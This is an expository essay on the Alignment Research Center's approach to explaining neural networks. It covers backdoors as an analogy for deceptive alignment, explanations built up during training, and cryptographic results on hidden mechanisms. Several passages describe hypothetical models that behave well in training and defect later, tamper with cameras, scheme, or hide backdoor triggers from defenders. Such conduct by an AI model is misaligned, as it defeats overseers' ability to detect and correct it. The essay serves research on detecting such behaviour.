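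ARC studied backdoors because they are analogous to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. The well-behaved model corresponds to *f*, the deceptive model corresponds to *f**, and an input that reveals that the model is not in training corresponds to the trigger. In deceptive alignment no attacker writes the model, so the analogy treats the training process as the adversary. ARC thinks ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a punctured key. It considers it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still cannot follow most of what happens inside neural networks.

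The fact that people cannot read a network is weak evidence for this looser kind of obfuscation, because an algorithm might still find the network's structure. The cryptographic results are about algorithms, but they apply only to carefully constructed circuits.

The analogy is also imperfect in the other direction, because the trigger in the game is random, whereas a deceptive model's behavior would depend on its own reasoning about whether it was in training. ARC therefore doubts that the method that wins the game for a defender with unlimited computing time would work against deceptive models. That method learns new models from samples, and if training produced deception once, retraining might produce it again. Mechanistic defenses may do better because they could look for the part of the network that detects when the model is not in training.

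The defender in the game also has less information than a developer would. The defender gets only the finished circuit, without the attacker's key, while a developer can observe the whole training process, which may be enough to expose a trigger despite the obfuscation. Under the cryptographic assumptions, the findability claim is false for arbitrary circuits that come with no record of how they were made.

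## The case that explanations can be built up during training

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its answer to the search problem on the fact that developers can watch the whole of training. It hopes to build the explanation while gradient descent builds the network, using a similar amount of compute, so that nobody has to recover the explanation from the finished weights.

### The argument of 2022

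In the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano named finding explanations as the main technical risk. He also argued that if researchers had a precise definition of an explanation and a fast way to check one, finding explanations would become a search problem with a score that a computer can calculate. The problem may still be hard, but researchers could attack it with the methods used to train neural networks.

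The simplest reason for hope is that an explanation may be no larger than the network it explains. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, has 175 billion parameters. Suppose an explanation of why the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated in its output also needs at most 175 billion parameters. If somebody had found the network by trying every possible setting of its parameters, trying every possible explanation would take no longer.

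Nobody trains networks that way, so Christiano next considers a local search, which tries small random changes to the network and keeps those that lower the loss. At every step, given a good explanation of the network before the change, the correction to the explanation must now be no larger than the change to the network. For example, suppose a change takes ten bits to specify, so the search tries about 1,000 candidates to find it. A ten-bit correction to the explanation would also take about 1,000 tries to find, but a thirty-bit correction would take about a billion. Christiano thinks that if the argument works for local search, it very plausibly works for gradient descent too.

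He also points out that explanations are not always smaller than the systems they explain. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update at once according to how many of their neighbors are alive. Its rules take perhaps 200 bits to state, but explaining some correlation on the grid might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells.

Christiano suggests that in such cases one can find the explanation by running the system. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Gliders can cause a strong correlation only if they often arise by chance, in which case anyone who simulates random cells will soon see some. A glider with a border of dead cells fills a 5 × 5 square. If each cell is alive half the time, a particular glider appears at a particular place with probability 2⁻²⁵, or about one in 34 million, so a random grid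 of a billion cells contains about thirty. Someone who uses as much computation to look for patterns as the system uses to simulate cells can therefore find gliders about as quickly as they emerge.

Christiano conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the network and running it. He claimed only that this looked plausible and that nobody had yet found a clear counterexample.

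### Two reasons for passing a test

Christiano argued that if the conjecture failed, there might be a worse problem. A model might be able to predict in detail what happens if it protects people and what happens if it tampers with the cameras so that people seem safe. He hoped that some efficient algorithm could then tell the two kinds of action apart. If none can, even perfect labels for every training example would not be enough to train a detector. He guessed that an argument showing that such distinctions are tractable would probably also show that finding explanations is tractable, so he planned to look for that argument first.

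One of Christiano's test cases was primality testing. A number can pass the Fermat test because it is prime, but 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 also passes for every *a* that shares no factor with it. Number theorists know how to tell such numbers from primes. For example, 2¹⁴⁰ leaves remainder 67 when divided by 561, and 67² leaves remainder 1. If 561 were prime, only numbers leaving remainder 1 or −1 could have a square that leaves remainder 1, so 561 is composite. Christiano wanted to know whether some mechanical procedure could turn the Fermat test into one that catches such exceptions.

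If the cryptographic assumptions behind the 2024 backdoor results hold, such distinctions can be intractable for someone who has only the finished circuit. The 2022 argument therefore has to rely on access to the training process.

### An explaining algorithm for every training algorithm

The Alignment Research Center made the idea more exact in 2025, in the train-and-explain version of the matching sampling principle. A training algorithm T takes a string of random bits *s*, called the seed, and returns weights θ = T(*s*). For gradient descent, the seed determines the initial weights and the random choice of training examples at each step. The claim has three nested parts:

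- for every architecture M there is an estimator G;
- for every training algorithm T there is an explaining algorithm E, which turns the same seed into an explanation π = E(*s*) in time O(Time(T));
- for every ε above zero, G meets the same requirements as in the main form of the principle, except that its error is averaged over random seeds *s* as well as random contexts *c*.

Writing 𝔼 for an average, to keep it apart from the algorithm E, the condition on the error is

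𝔼_{c,s}[(G(T(*s*), E(*s*), *c*, ε) − 𝔼_x[M_{T(s)}(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² 𝔼_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(*c*, *x*)]].

Because E has the same seed as T, it can rerun the training and observe every step. Suppose T uses the seed to draw two large random primes, multiplies them, and stores only the product in the weights. Anyone who has only the weights would have to factor the product to recover the primes, but E can draw the same two primes and write them into π. Similarly, if T picks a program at random and obfuscates it, E can record the source program and the random bits. So constructions whose maker knows the secret do not refute the train-and-explain version, although they do keep people who start from the finished network from finding the explanation.

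If E takes as long as T, training and explaining a model takes twice as long as training it alone. ARC calls this an alignment tax of 100% and considers it a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe. If neither algorithm has a time limit, T can choose the worst possible weights and E can choose the most helpful explanation, which gives the main form of the principle. ARC expects the principle to hold under any limit on time or memory that T and E share.

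The accuracy requirement is an average over seeds, so E may fail on a few of them. A developer who trains a single model uses a single seed, so a good explanation is very likely but not guaranteed.

### An explanation that nobody can check

Sometimes E can detect a fact but can't give a short argument for it. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, T tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is, by chance, much larger than its structure would suggest.

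For example, suppose every setting gives a different random function from 20 bits to 0 or 1, and T computes the average output for a million settings and keeps the highest. With 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs, the averages vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. The highest of a million is typically about 0.5024, almost five standard deviations above 0.5. Now suppose G has time to run 100,000 inputs, and π contains only the information that the outputs look random. G therefore counts half of the remaining outputs as 1s, which makes its estimate too low by about 0.0021. This is larger than the typical error of random sampling with 100,000 runs, which is 0.0016.

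E can correct this by reporting that θ was the highest of a million, since G can then add the expected excess. But no short argument shows that the report is true. G could check it only by repeating T's trials or running most of the inputs, and it doesn't have time for either, so it has to use the report unchecked.

ARC thinks this is acceptable because the principle guarantees accuracy on average over the randomness of training, whether or not anyone can verify π. ARC also says that π should leave out facts that are true by accident, but include an odd fact if the training process selected for it.

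This fits poorly with the 2022 argument, which relied on a verifier to score candidate explanations during a search. No fast verifier can score the report that θ was the highest of a million, and E can produce that report only by recording what T did. Without a fast verifier, π is convincing only to people who trust whoever ran E. A developer could give an outside auditor a false explanation, and the auditor might have no practical way to find out.

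### A two-layer network with a trained second layer

The first trained network that ARC seriously attempted has one very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random and fixed. Gradient descent adjusts only the second-layer weights *v*, which lead from the hidden layer to the output, to match a target function. The task is to estimate the network's average output on normally distributed inputs at least as well as sampling does, and to produce π in linear time from a complete training transcript.

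For networks with random weights, ARC uses cumulant propagation. Cumulants are summary statistics. The low-order ones are means, variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones describe correlations among three or more quantities. The method calculates them layer by layer, up to the highest order there is time to compute. It may fail here because *v* could make the high-order cumulants, which the method leaves out, the largest.

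The Alignment Research Center instead approximates the number that reaches the output unit, *f*(*x*), by a polynomial in the inputs. It arranges the coefficients of the degree-*d* terms in a *d*-dimensional table, or tensor, whose side length is the number of inputs. Each cumulant of *f* is an infinite sum of terms built by multiplying copies of these tensors together. The cumulants determine the network's average output.

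The explanation π consists of the tensors. With 100 inputs, the tensor of degree 3 has a million entries. Since the length of π may be at most a constant multiple of the length of *v*, the method needs a hidden layer with on the order of a million units to fit this tensor.

ARC believes it can learn the tensors in parallel with gradient descent, and a simple calculation makes this plausible. The number *f*(*x*) is a sum over the hidden units, weighted by *v*, so each tensor is a weighted sum of fixed tensors, one for each unit. When a training step changes *v*, the correction to each tensor is also a weighted sum of these fixed tensors. Adding up that sum unit by unit would take more computation than the training step. But when the layer is very wide and random, the sum should be close to an average that depends only on the training example and the network's error on it.

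Even with the tensors, ARC still has to evaluate the infinite sums. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is far larger than the input. Otherwise, ARC needs a fast way to multiply the tensors and identify terms that are too small to matter. ARC reported substantial partial progress on this in 2025, but it did not announce a solution in the posts it had listed by late May 2026.

A solution would also cover only a narrow case, as ARC acknowledges. The hidden units stay random, so the network never learns new intermediate features, and learning those features is much of what training does in deeper networks.

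ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the plan to a proof by induction. Networks with random weights are the base case, because every network starts that way. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the explanation after each gradient step, for example by identifying which high-order correlations have become important. This is a more concrete version of the stepwise condition from 2022. ARC doesn't yet have such an algorithm for trained networks in general and expects finding one to be much harder than the base case.

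### Recording structure before it can be hidden

Mike Winer of ARC argues in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC has to watch a model's training and note each new structure as it enters the weights. Most cryptographers believe that obfuscation is possible, and he reasons that if someone could obfuscate a model's weights, analyzing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. Winer describes obfuscation as hiding everything about a program except its outputs. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees less than this, but it was enough to defeat the defender in the backdoor game.

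In Winer's plan, whenever the model learns a fact, the explanation gains that fact too. Suppose a model has learned that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but would ruin the ozone layer, and no human knows this. A person reviewing the model's proposal to manufacture them might approve it. An estimator whose explanation contained the same chemistry should output a high probability of catastrophe. Winer also counts rules of thumb as facts, such as which moves to consider in a certain kind of Go position. He thinks extracting all these facts from a finished model would be infeasible, but extracting them from the training process is probably possible.

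Winer says this loosely amounts to training a second model that is known to be honest. He expects developers would use the mechanistic model to align an ordinary network and then deploy the ordinary one for economic reasons.

The argument from obfuscation supports watching training, but it gives no method for recognizing a structure as it forms. A complete log of gradient descent consists of weights and small changes to them, and can be as hard to interpret as the finished network.

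### Explanations as programs that produce the network

Winer's suggestion for what to record comes from the theory of description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while a random string of the same length has about the highest possible, even though "it's random" describes everything important about it.

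Sophistication is meant to measure only the structure. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. For example, writing each of half a million random bits twice produces a million-bit string with a Kolmogorov complexity of about 500,000 bits. Its sophistication is tiny, because a short program can specify the set of all strings with doubled bits, and this string is a typical member of that set.

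For a network, the idea is to find a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. The estimator could then treat the network as a typical sample from that distribution. Winer describes this as turning worst-case problems into average-case ones, and ARC already has methods for some average-case problems.

Winer's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without a training set. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce its network exactly, so a very short program can describe the network completely. This description is nearly useless to the estimator, though, because running the program means repeating the entire training. He therefore suggests that π could contain a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run. The short programs would describe where the structure came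 from, and the long ones would let the estimator use it within its time limit.

If someone has kept a network's training code, data and seed, these form a trivial description of the network, just as the source and random bits do for an obfuscated circuit. They accurately describe where the weights came from, but they are inadequate under the limits on length and time, because the training data can be much longer than the weights and G has only enough time for about 1/ε² runs of the network.

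Compressing the weights can also miss the structure. ARC gives the example of a model that first computes a one-way function of its own weights and then works with the result. The weights might look random while the result is highly structured, so the explanation would have to compress the result instead. ARC's 2025 statement of the principle also left open whether E, the explaining process, would always have enough time to find the corresponding compression when the training process has enough time to find structured weights.

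Winer calls many of these thoughts half-baked and says ARC does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". He thinks good toy examples would help a lot, and that continued failure to find any would be a serious warning sign.

### When E is made to fit T

In the train-and-explain version, for every T there is an E, so E may depend on T in any way. Taken literally, this allows E to be an enormous table with a suitable π for every possible seed. Looking up an entry takes only as long as reading the seed and writing out π, so the limit on running time does not exclude the table. If good explanations exist for all networks, the table exists, so the train-and-explain version follows from the existence claim alone. ARC clearly intends something stronger, since it describes E as working alongside T and building up the explanation. The statement would need a limit on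 the length of E's code to express this.

Even with a limit on E's length, E can exist for a particular T when the developer who runs T has no way to obtain it. Suppose T's code contains an RSA modulus that somebody else generated, and T copies it into the weights. An E with the two prime factors in its code need only be slightly longer than T, but nobody except the key's owner could write that E without factoring the modulus.

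It is probably too much to ask for a single E that works for every T, given T's code and a record of the run. T might contain an obfuscated program and copy it into the weights, and E would again have to explain a finished object with no record of how it was made. A useful claim has to lie somewhere in between, for example that one explaining algorithm works for gradient descent on any reasonable data. The two-layer problem has roughly this form, because the same algorithm has to work for any target function.

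Even this claim assumes that someone recorded all of training. Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, asked what would happen if a company no longer trained models from scratch and only adapted a base model it had built years earlier. He believed ARC's position was that this could be fatal to its plans, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

### Structure that no step displays

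E can copy anything that T computes, but T may never compute the reason for the property it selects. Suppose T draws random 2,048-bit numbers, runs the Fermat test on each, and stores the first one that the test shows to be composite. E can copy every step and still not obtain any factors, because T never computes them. Similarly, gradient descent calculates which small changes lower the loss, but nothing in that calculation describes how the resulting network works.

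This example does not refute the train-and-explain version, because G only has to match sampling. Suppose the network outputs 1 whenever a random number *x* shares a factor with the stored number. G can find the small prime factors by trial division and calculate how often *x* is a multiple of at least one of them. A prime factor much larger than 1/ε² divides *x* so rarely that someone who samples 1/ε² values of *x* would probably never draw a multiple of it. G can ignore such factors and still do about as well as sampling.

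The missing factors could matter for the rare events that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ultimately wants to predict. ARC mentions a model that acts catastrophically when it encounters the factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. ARC wants to train this behavior out of the model without factoring the number. An explanation can make that possible only if it describes how the model recognizes the factors, since neither E nor any person can produce the input.

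Christiano's stepwise condition can also fail when a small change gives an old part of the network a new role. For example, training might gradually build a large component that has no effect on the output, then connect it in a single step. Only a few weights change in that step, but if E has not already explained the component, it has to explain all of it at once. E can avoid this by explaining everything as training builds it, but that requires E to find structure that does not yet affect the loss. Christiano stated the condition in 2022 without arguing that real training satisfies it.

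### How to divide the search effort

While Matolcsi was at ARC, the organization planned to write a loss function for the quality of explanations and to search for good ones with a budget set as a percentage of the compute used in training. The search would first find explanations for the most important and most accessible parts of the model's behavior. ARC hoped it would cover every part that could hide deception before the budget ran out.

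Matolcsi warned that the search might use up its whole budget on facts that the model had never derived, such as gravity causing both the fall of apples and the Moon's orbit, and never reach the deception. Like people, a model could also have countless psychological quirks without any information about their causes.

Another idea was to direct the search with a catastrophe detector, a slow but trusted program that decides whether a proposed action is catastrophic. The search would treat the model and the detector as one system and explain only why the detector rarely raises an alarm, so that it focused on the parts of the model relevant to catastrophes. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no plan for tracing the signal back through the detector to those parts. Timing was also a problem, because language models do most of their learning by predicting the next word, before anyone has chosen the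 behavior that needs explaining. An explanation built at that stage would have to be general enough to adapt to any later question.

A commenter on Matolcsi's posts replied that gradient descent already divides a model's capacity between memorized facts and general theories without anyone specifying which is which. If the search for explanations ran parallel to training in the right way, it might inherit the same division. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training allocates capacity to whatever improves the model's performance, while the explanation must also account for scheming, which may not improve performance.

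Christiano replied in 2026 that π should describe all the structure the network has learned and leave the unstructured details to G. That removes the need to divide the effort in this way, at least for purely computational systems. For the model that knows about apples and the Moon, π could record the two facts separately if the weights do. Deriving gravity would be worthwhile only if, without it, the estimates were still worse than sampling.

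The reply gives the search a reasonable stopping point, but it also makes the findability claim more demanding. Under the old plan, an explanation could leave out much of the network as long as it covered anything that might hide deception. Now it has to be exhaustive, and E has to be updated to account for everything that training adds.

### Two bets and their odds

In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano described the existence and findability claims as ARC's two bets. He considered the first very likely to be true and gave the second less than even odds. The second bet is that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it was. He called this a hypothesis about scaling laws, meaning how the difficulty of finding and explaining phenomena grows as they become more complex.

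His main reason for optimism is the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex phenomena, so perhaps it could also find explanations for them, if researchers knew how to set up the search.

The history gives more reason to expect that an explanation will eventually be found than that finding it will be easy. Mathematicians waited a century for the complete factorization of 2²⁵¹ − 1, for example. People also tend to notice patterns in subjects they already partly understand, which gives them a start on the explanation. Gradient descent can find structure without such understanding, so explaining a structure could take much more work relative to finding it in networks than it did in mathematics.

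Christiano puts the chance at about 10% that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Christiano's figure is at the bottom of the 10–20% range that Matolcsi reported for his former colleagues. Success would require more than winning the second bet. ARC would have to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the methods to models trained on real-world data, and produce estimates good enough to answer questions that are intractable for sampling.

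Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that, if the plan fails, ARC will find out within six to twelve months. He says ARC cannot yet give the exhaustive explanations it wants for even the simplest trained networks, and that it is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training. Researchers can therefore test the second bet on small networks, by comparing how explanation and training scale, long before anyone tries to explain a frontier model.

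One commenter said the plan sounded like a bet on P = NP. Christiano answered that it might well fail but was not really related to that problem. The train-and-explain version covers only networks produced by a computationally feasible process, and E can observe that process. Similarly, the owner of an RSA key knows its factors whether or not P equals NP. But nobody already knows the structure of a network trained by gradient descent, so the train-and-explain version depends on how much of that structure becomes visible during training.

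## Whether gradient training can hide a mechanism without an adversary

Few researchers dispute that someone can deliberately build an unreadable network. They disagree about whether ordinary training, where nobody chooses the weights to hide anything, can also produce one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is betting that explanations can be found. It is right only if trained networks rarely contain structure as well hidden as a cryptographer could make it, or if such structure is visible while it forms.

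### Averages over keys, seeds and questions

Cryptographic hardness is an average-case property, so calling trained networks typical cases does not by itself distinguish them from cryptosystems. Cryptographers need almost every randomly generated key to be hard to break, because a cryptosystem with only one unbreakable key would be useless. The worst-case element is that a person chose the recipe for generating keys. RSA, for example, uses products of two large primes rather than typical integers.

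The train-and-explain version of the matching sampling principle averages over the random seeds of training runs. This doesn't rule out cryptographic hardness, because a seed can serve as a key. If a training algorithm draws two large primes and stores only their product, almost every seed gives a network that outsiders cannot fully explain. One can still hope that training setups nobody chose to hide a mechanism produce networks that are easier to explain. But this is hard even to state as a theorem, because nobody has a probability distribution over such setups.

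Both forms of the principle also average over questions about a network, which can conceal rare behavior. Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability in almost every context, and an estimator has to match the accuracy of 10,000 samples. The permitted mean squared error is then 0.000025. Being completely wrong in one context in a million adds only 0.000001, or 4% of the permitted error. Matching a million samples lowers the permitted error to 0.00000025, which makes the same mistake too large. So an explanation can satisfy the principle at one level of precision and still miss a mechanism that matters very much to the network's users.

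| Claim | Must hold for every | Averages over |
|---|---|---|
| RSA keys are hard to factor | efficient factoring method | keys |
| Matching sampling principle, main form | setting of the weights | questions |
| Train-and-explain version | training algorithm | seeds and questions |
| Winer's average-case form | architecture | random weights |

The last row comes from Winer's 2026 account of ARC's research, in which the estimator only has to match sampling over random instances of an architecture. A network has random weights before training, so success on these instances gives little evidence about what training might hide.

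### Why hiding seems to need a designer

People who obfuscate a program or plant a clique know the secret from the start, but gradient descent starts with no readable version of the mechanism to scramble. It makes many small changes to the weights, each in a direction that lowers the loss on the current examples. Scrambling a mechanism does not lower the loss, because two networks that compute the same function have the same loss. Obfuscated programs are also usually much larger than their sources, so a network may not have enough weights to hold an obfuscated mechanism.

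However, the loss doesn't favor the readable network either. Far more scrambled networks than readable ones may compute a given function, in which case a low-loss network picked at random would probably be scrambled. The case for optimism therefore has to rest on the path that training takes. The network starts with random weights and improves only when a small change produces a measurable gain, so each part of a mechanism should be useful, or close to useful, by the time training adds the next part. Research on what gradient descent can learn gives this argument some support.

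### Functions that give no partial credit

A parity function returns 1 when an odd number of the bits in a chosen subset of its *n* input bits are 1. If the subset is secret, anyone with slightly more than *n* random examples can usually find it by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. But a guess that leaves out only one of the chosen bits agrees with the true parity on exactly half of all inputs, which is no better than random guessing.

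Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that this defeats full gradient descent, in which every step uses the average gradient over all possible inputs. Their theorem covers any network of polynomial size, with any starting weights, under these conditions:

- training takes fewer than 2^(*n*/10) steps;
- the learning rate is at most 2^(*n*/10), and so is the range of the derivatives;
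- every step adds random noise to the weights, with variance at least 2^(−*n*/10).

For all sufficiently large *n*, the trained network then fails to reach an accuracy of 1/2 + 2^(−*n*/10) in predicting a random parity. If 1,000 bits is large enough, even 10³⁰ steps would not help, and noise with a variance of about 10⁻³⁰ would prevent learning.

The reason is that no function can resemble many parities at once. If a network outputs 1 or −1, the squares of its correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to exactly 1, so its correlation with a randomly chosen parity is typically about 2^(−n/2), or 10⁻¹⁵ for 100 bits. The average gradient's signal about the secret subset is similarly faint, and a tiny amount of noise drowns it out. Abbe and Sandon point out that the same amount of noise in the examples themselves would not stop Gaussian elimination, so the failure comes from averaging the examples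 together.

They also prove a more general bound. The cross-predictability CP of a class of functions is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from it. If each step uses *m* fresh examples and adds noise with standard deviation σ, the final accuracy is at most

1/2 + (*J*/σ) × (1/*m* + CP)^(1/4),

where *J* is the total size of the updates that the network would receive if the labels were random. For parities of *k* bits out of *n*, CP is about one over the number of possible subsets. With 100 input bits there are 161,700 subsets of three bits and about 17 trillion subsets of ten. Full gradient descent with polynomial resources can learn random parities of *k* bits only if *k* stays bounded as *n* grows.

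Results like these belong to the theory of statistical queries. A statistical-query learner receives only averages over the data, each accurate to within some tolerance, rather than individual examples. Ordinary training uses batches of examples, which makes the bound much weaker. With a million examples per batch, the last factor in the formula is about 0.03, so the bound is uninformative unless *J*/σ is below about 16.

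*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) showed that what stochastic gradient descent can learn depends on the batch size *b* and the rounding error ρ in the gradients. When *b* is well above log(*n*)/ρ², it can do no more than a statistical-query learner. Given a suitable model, it can imitate any method that learns from examples when *b* is below 1/(8ρ). With about ten bits of precision, this imitation is possible for batches of fewer than 128 examples, while the statistical-query limit applies only to batches well above a million times log(*n*). Many practical batch sizes lie in between, where neither result applies.

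Gradient training can learn parities in practice when they depend on only a few bits. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning (2022)* reports that stochastic gradient descent learns them near the computational limit.

A cryptographic limit applies at any batch size. If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time method can learn to predict pseudorandom functions from examples. Abbe and colleagues note that this includes gradient descent run for polynomially many steps.

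### Learning a hard function and containing one

Training on examples will therefore not reproduce the pseudorandom functions that cryptographers use to hide backdoors. But a network could still contain a mechanism hidden by a hard-to-analyze function that nobody chose. Very wide tanh networks already behave almost like random functions before any training.

How hard a function is to learn is also a poor guide to how hard it is to explain a network that computes it. Parities are hard to learn, but if a network did learn one, anyone could find the secret subset by flipping the input bits one at a time and noting which flips change the output. The obfuscated circuit that recognizes the factors of an RSA modulus returns 0 on all but two of its inputs, so a learner that always answers 0 is almost perfectly accurate, yet nobody can feasibly extract the factors from the circuit. The lower bounds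 limit what gradient descent can learn from data, but they don't limit how obscurely the weights can represent something simple.

Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, weaken another argument for optimism, which is that training is noisy and one wrong gate can ruin a cryptographic construction. In their setting, an adversary picks the weights of a three-layer ReLU network, and then random noise changes every weight slightly. A learner sees the network's outputs on normally distributed inputs and must predict its outputs on new ones. They prove that no efficient algorithm can always do this, assuming that there are pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits. So a network can remain hard to learn after its weights are slightly perturbed. But the learner sees only examples, and someone who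 could read the noisy weights might find the network easy to explain.

### Starting weights that contain a program

Abbe and Sandon's other main theorem is the strongest formal reason not to assume that gradient descent is too simple to hide anything. If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples with a certain accuracy, then some polynomial-size network reaches almost the same accuracy when stochastic gradient descent trains it on one example at a time. The starting weights are not random, but they take only polynomial time to compute and do not depend on which function the network must learn. The result still holds with small amounts of noise in the weights. Such a network can learn parities, because training on single examples avoids the averaging that prevents full gradient descent from learning them.

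In effect, the starting weights contain a computer, and the gradient updates write to its memory. An efficient learning algorithm could learn a rule, obfuscate it and erase the original, so gradient descent might do the same from suitable starting weights. The theorem does not quite prove this, because it guarantees only that the final network is accurate, and an emulation might leave readable traces of earlier steps in the weights. But the theorem rules out any simple argument that small gradient updates cannot carry out a complicated procedure.

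Somebody still has to design those starting weights before training begins. Abbe and Sandon show that noisy full gradient descent fails to learn any typical parity when it starts from ordinary random weights. They conjecture more broadly that if the average squared correlation between a target function and a random network shrinks faster than any polynomial, neither full nor stochastic gradient descent from a random start can learn the function in polynomially many steps, even without added noise.

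Small steps also seem to remove much of training's ability to emulate other algorithms. Another of their theorems applies to stochastic gradient descent that starts from slightly perturbed weights and adds a little noise at each step. If the learning rate falls while the number of steps rises in proportion, accuracy on parities approaches chance, provided the first three derivatives of the loss remain moderate. The noise can be much smaller than the updates themselves. This is some of the best support for the view that gradual training cannot run arbitrary algorithms, although the theorem is about learning parities, not hiding mechanisms.

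The results for random starts don't cover fine-tuning, which starts from trained weights. A network that has learned to carry out many kinds of computation may be closer than a random one to Abbe and Sandon's special starting point. Nobody has shown that this ability would lead to hidden mechanisms during fine-tuning, but results that assume a random start don't rule it out.

### The difficulty of finding circuits

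Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small group of units that produces a behavior. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard this search is in multilayer perceptrons, the simplest layered networks. In one of their problems, the searcher gets a network, an input and a number *u*, and has to find at most *u* neurons that by themselves produce the same output on that input as the whole network, or report that there are none.

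This problem is NP-hard, and it remains hard for shallow networks. For many such problems, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient methods that find approximately the smallest circuit or that fail in only a few cases. Requiring the circuit to match the network on every input can make the search harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit then means showing that it never disagrees with the network, much like showing that a Boolean circuit never outputs 1.

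These theorems show that a small circuit, a kind of explanation people actually use, may exist even though no fast method finds it in every case. But the proofs, like most hardness proofs, translate other hard problems into the one being studied, in this case by building networks whose weights encode the original problem. Gradient descent may never produce anything similar. Trained networks are also such a small fraction of all possible networks that a search method could fail on most networks and still work on every trained one.

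Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know too little about interpretability problems to justify further assumptions. They also think experiments suggest that worst-case analysis captures a lower bound on difficulty in practice. Existing search methods often disagree with one another, and the circuits they find often fail to reproduce the network's behavior. This is evidence that the problem is difficult in practice, but it could equally mean that current methods are poor. A theorem about the worst case doesn't show which explanation is right, since typical cases may be much easier.

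A less demanding goal can make the search easy. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that reproduces the behavior and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it, though other neurons may be superfluous. If we remove neurons in a fixed order until none remain, the behavior is present at the start and absent at the end, so at some point removing one more neuron destroys it. Binary search can find such a point in a million-neuron network with about twenty tests.

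*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also aims to discover circuits automatically with provable guarantees. A method can guarantee properties of the circuit it returns without contradicting the hardness results, which rule out only methods that are fast and find a small enough circuit in every network. ARC does not need the smallest circuit either, only an explanation that gives accurate estimates.

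### Mechanisms that nobody hid

Some mathematical structure is hard to see even though nobody put it there to deceive anyone. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano examines why primes and the composite number 561 both pass the Fermat test. In both cases, subtracting 1 from any prime factor of the number *n* gives a divisor of *n* − 1, but for very different reasons. A prime's only prime factor is itself, so subtracting 1 gives *n* − 1. The prime factors of 561 are 3, 11 and 17, and subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560.

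The stronger tests that tell the two cases apart date from the 1970s, much later than the Fermat test. Christiano can easily imagine gradient descent learning the Fermat test with no way to learn a stronger one. The stronger tests are more complicated, so finding them might take much more work. He would like to specify a stronger test as a modification of the Fermat test that takes fewer parameters than the Fermat test itself, for example by marking which parts to randomize. He knows of no obvious way to do this, but thinks one may exist.

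A calculation can also depend on a structure without making it explicit. Suppose a company wants to give each of its workers a different job. It makes a square table with a row for each worker and a column for each job, and enters a random number where the worker can do the job and 0 where they can't. If the determinant is not zero, a complete assignment exists, but the determinant doesn't show which worker gets which job. So Christiano does not think we can assume that a structure is visible whenever it affects the result.

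There are fast ways to test primality and to find assignments, so neither example has structure that resists recovery. Christiano had no example of a function with two clearly distinct mechanisms for the same output and no known efficient way to tell which one was responsible on a given input. He did not consider this lack of examples strong evidence that distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished, partly because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to say what would count as a counterexample. He gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering with sensors.

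### Weak points in honestly trained networks

A result from July 2026 comes closer to structure hidden without an adversary. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) studied feedforward networks with discrete inputs, a frozen first layer of random Gaussian weights that compresses the input, and later layers that roughly preserve distances. They proved that a trainer can know secret weak points in such a network even though the distribution of its weights is close in total variation distance to that of an honestly trained network.

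Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance between tampered and honestly trained networks is 1%, no test can tell them apart with an advantage of more than one percentage point, even with unlimited computing time. Having a certain kind of weak point is one such event, so if every tampered network has one, at least 99% of honestly trained networks must have one too. The dishonest trainer knows a weak point in the tampered network, but an honest trainer has no feasible way to find one.

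Bogdanov and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, all networks of this type contain weak points that no efficient algorithm can find. They consider this surprising because cryptographic hardness normally requires careful design, and small changes tend to destroy it. In these networks, it appears in a random compression step that engineers use for ordinary reasons.

The weak points are pairs of different inputs to which the network gives almost the same output. They come from the frozen layer, so gradient descent did not create them. A layer that maps a huge number of discrete inputs to a few output numbers must give some of those inputs nearly the same output, just as some people in a large enough crowd must share a birthday. Such pairs are practically certain to arise by chance, so the no-coincidence principle does not apply to them.

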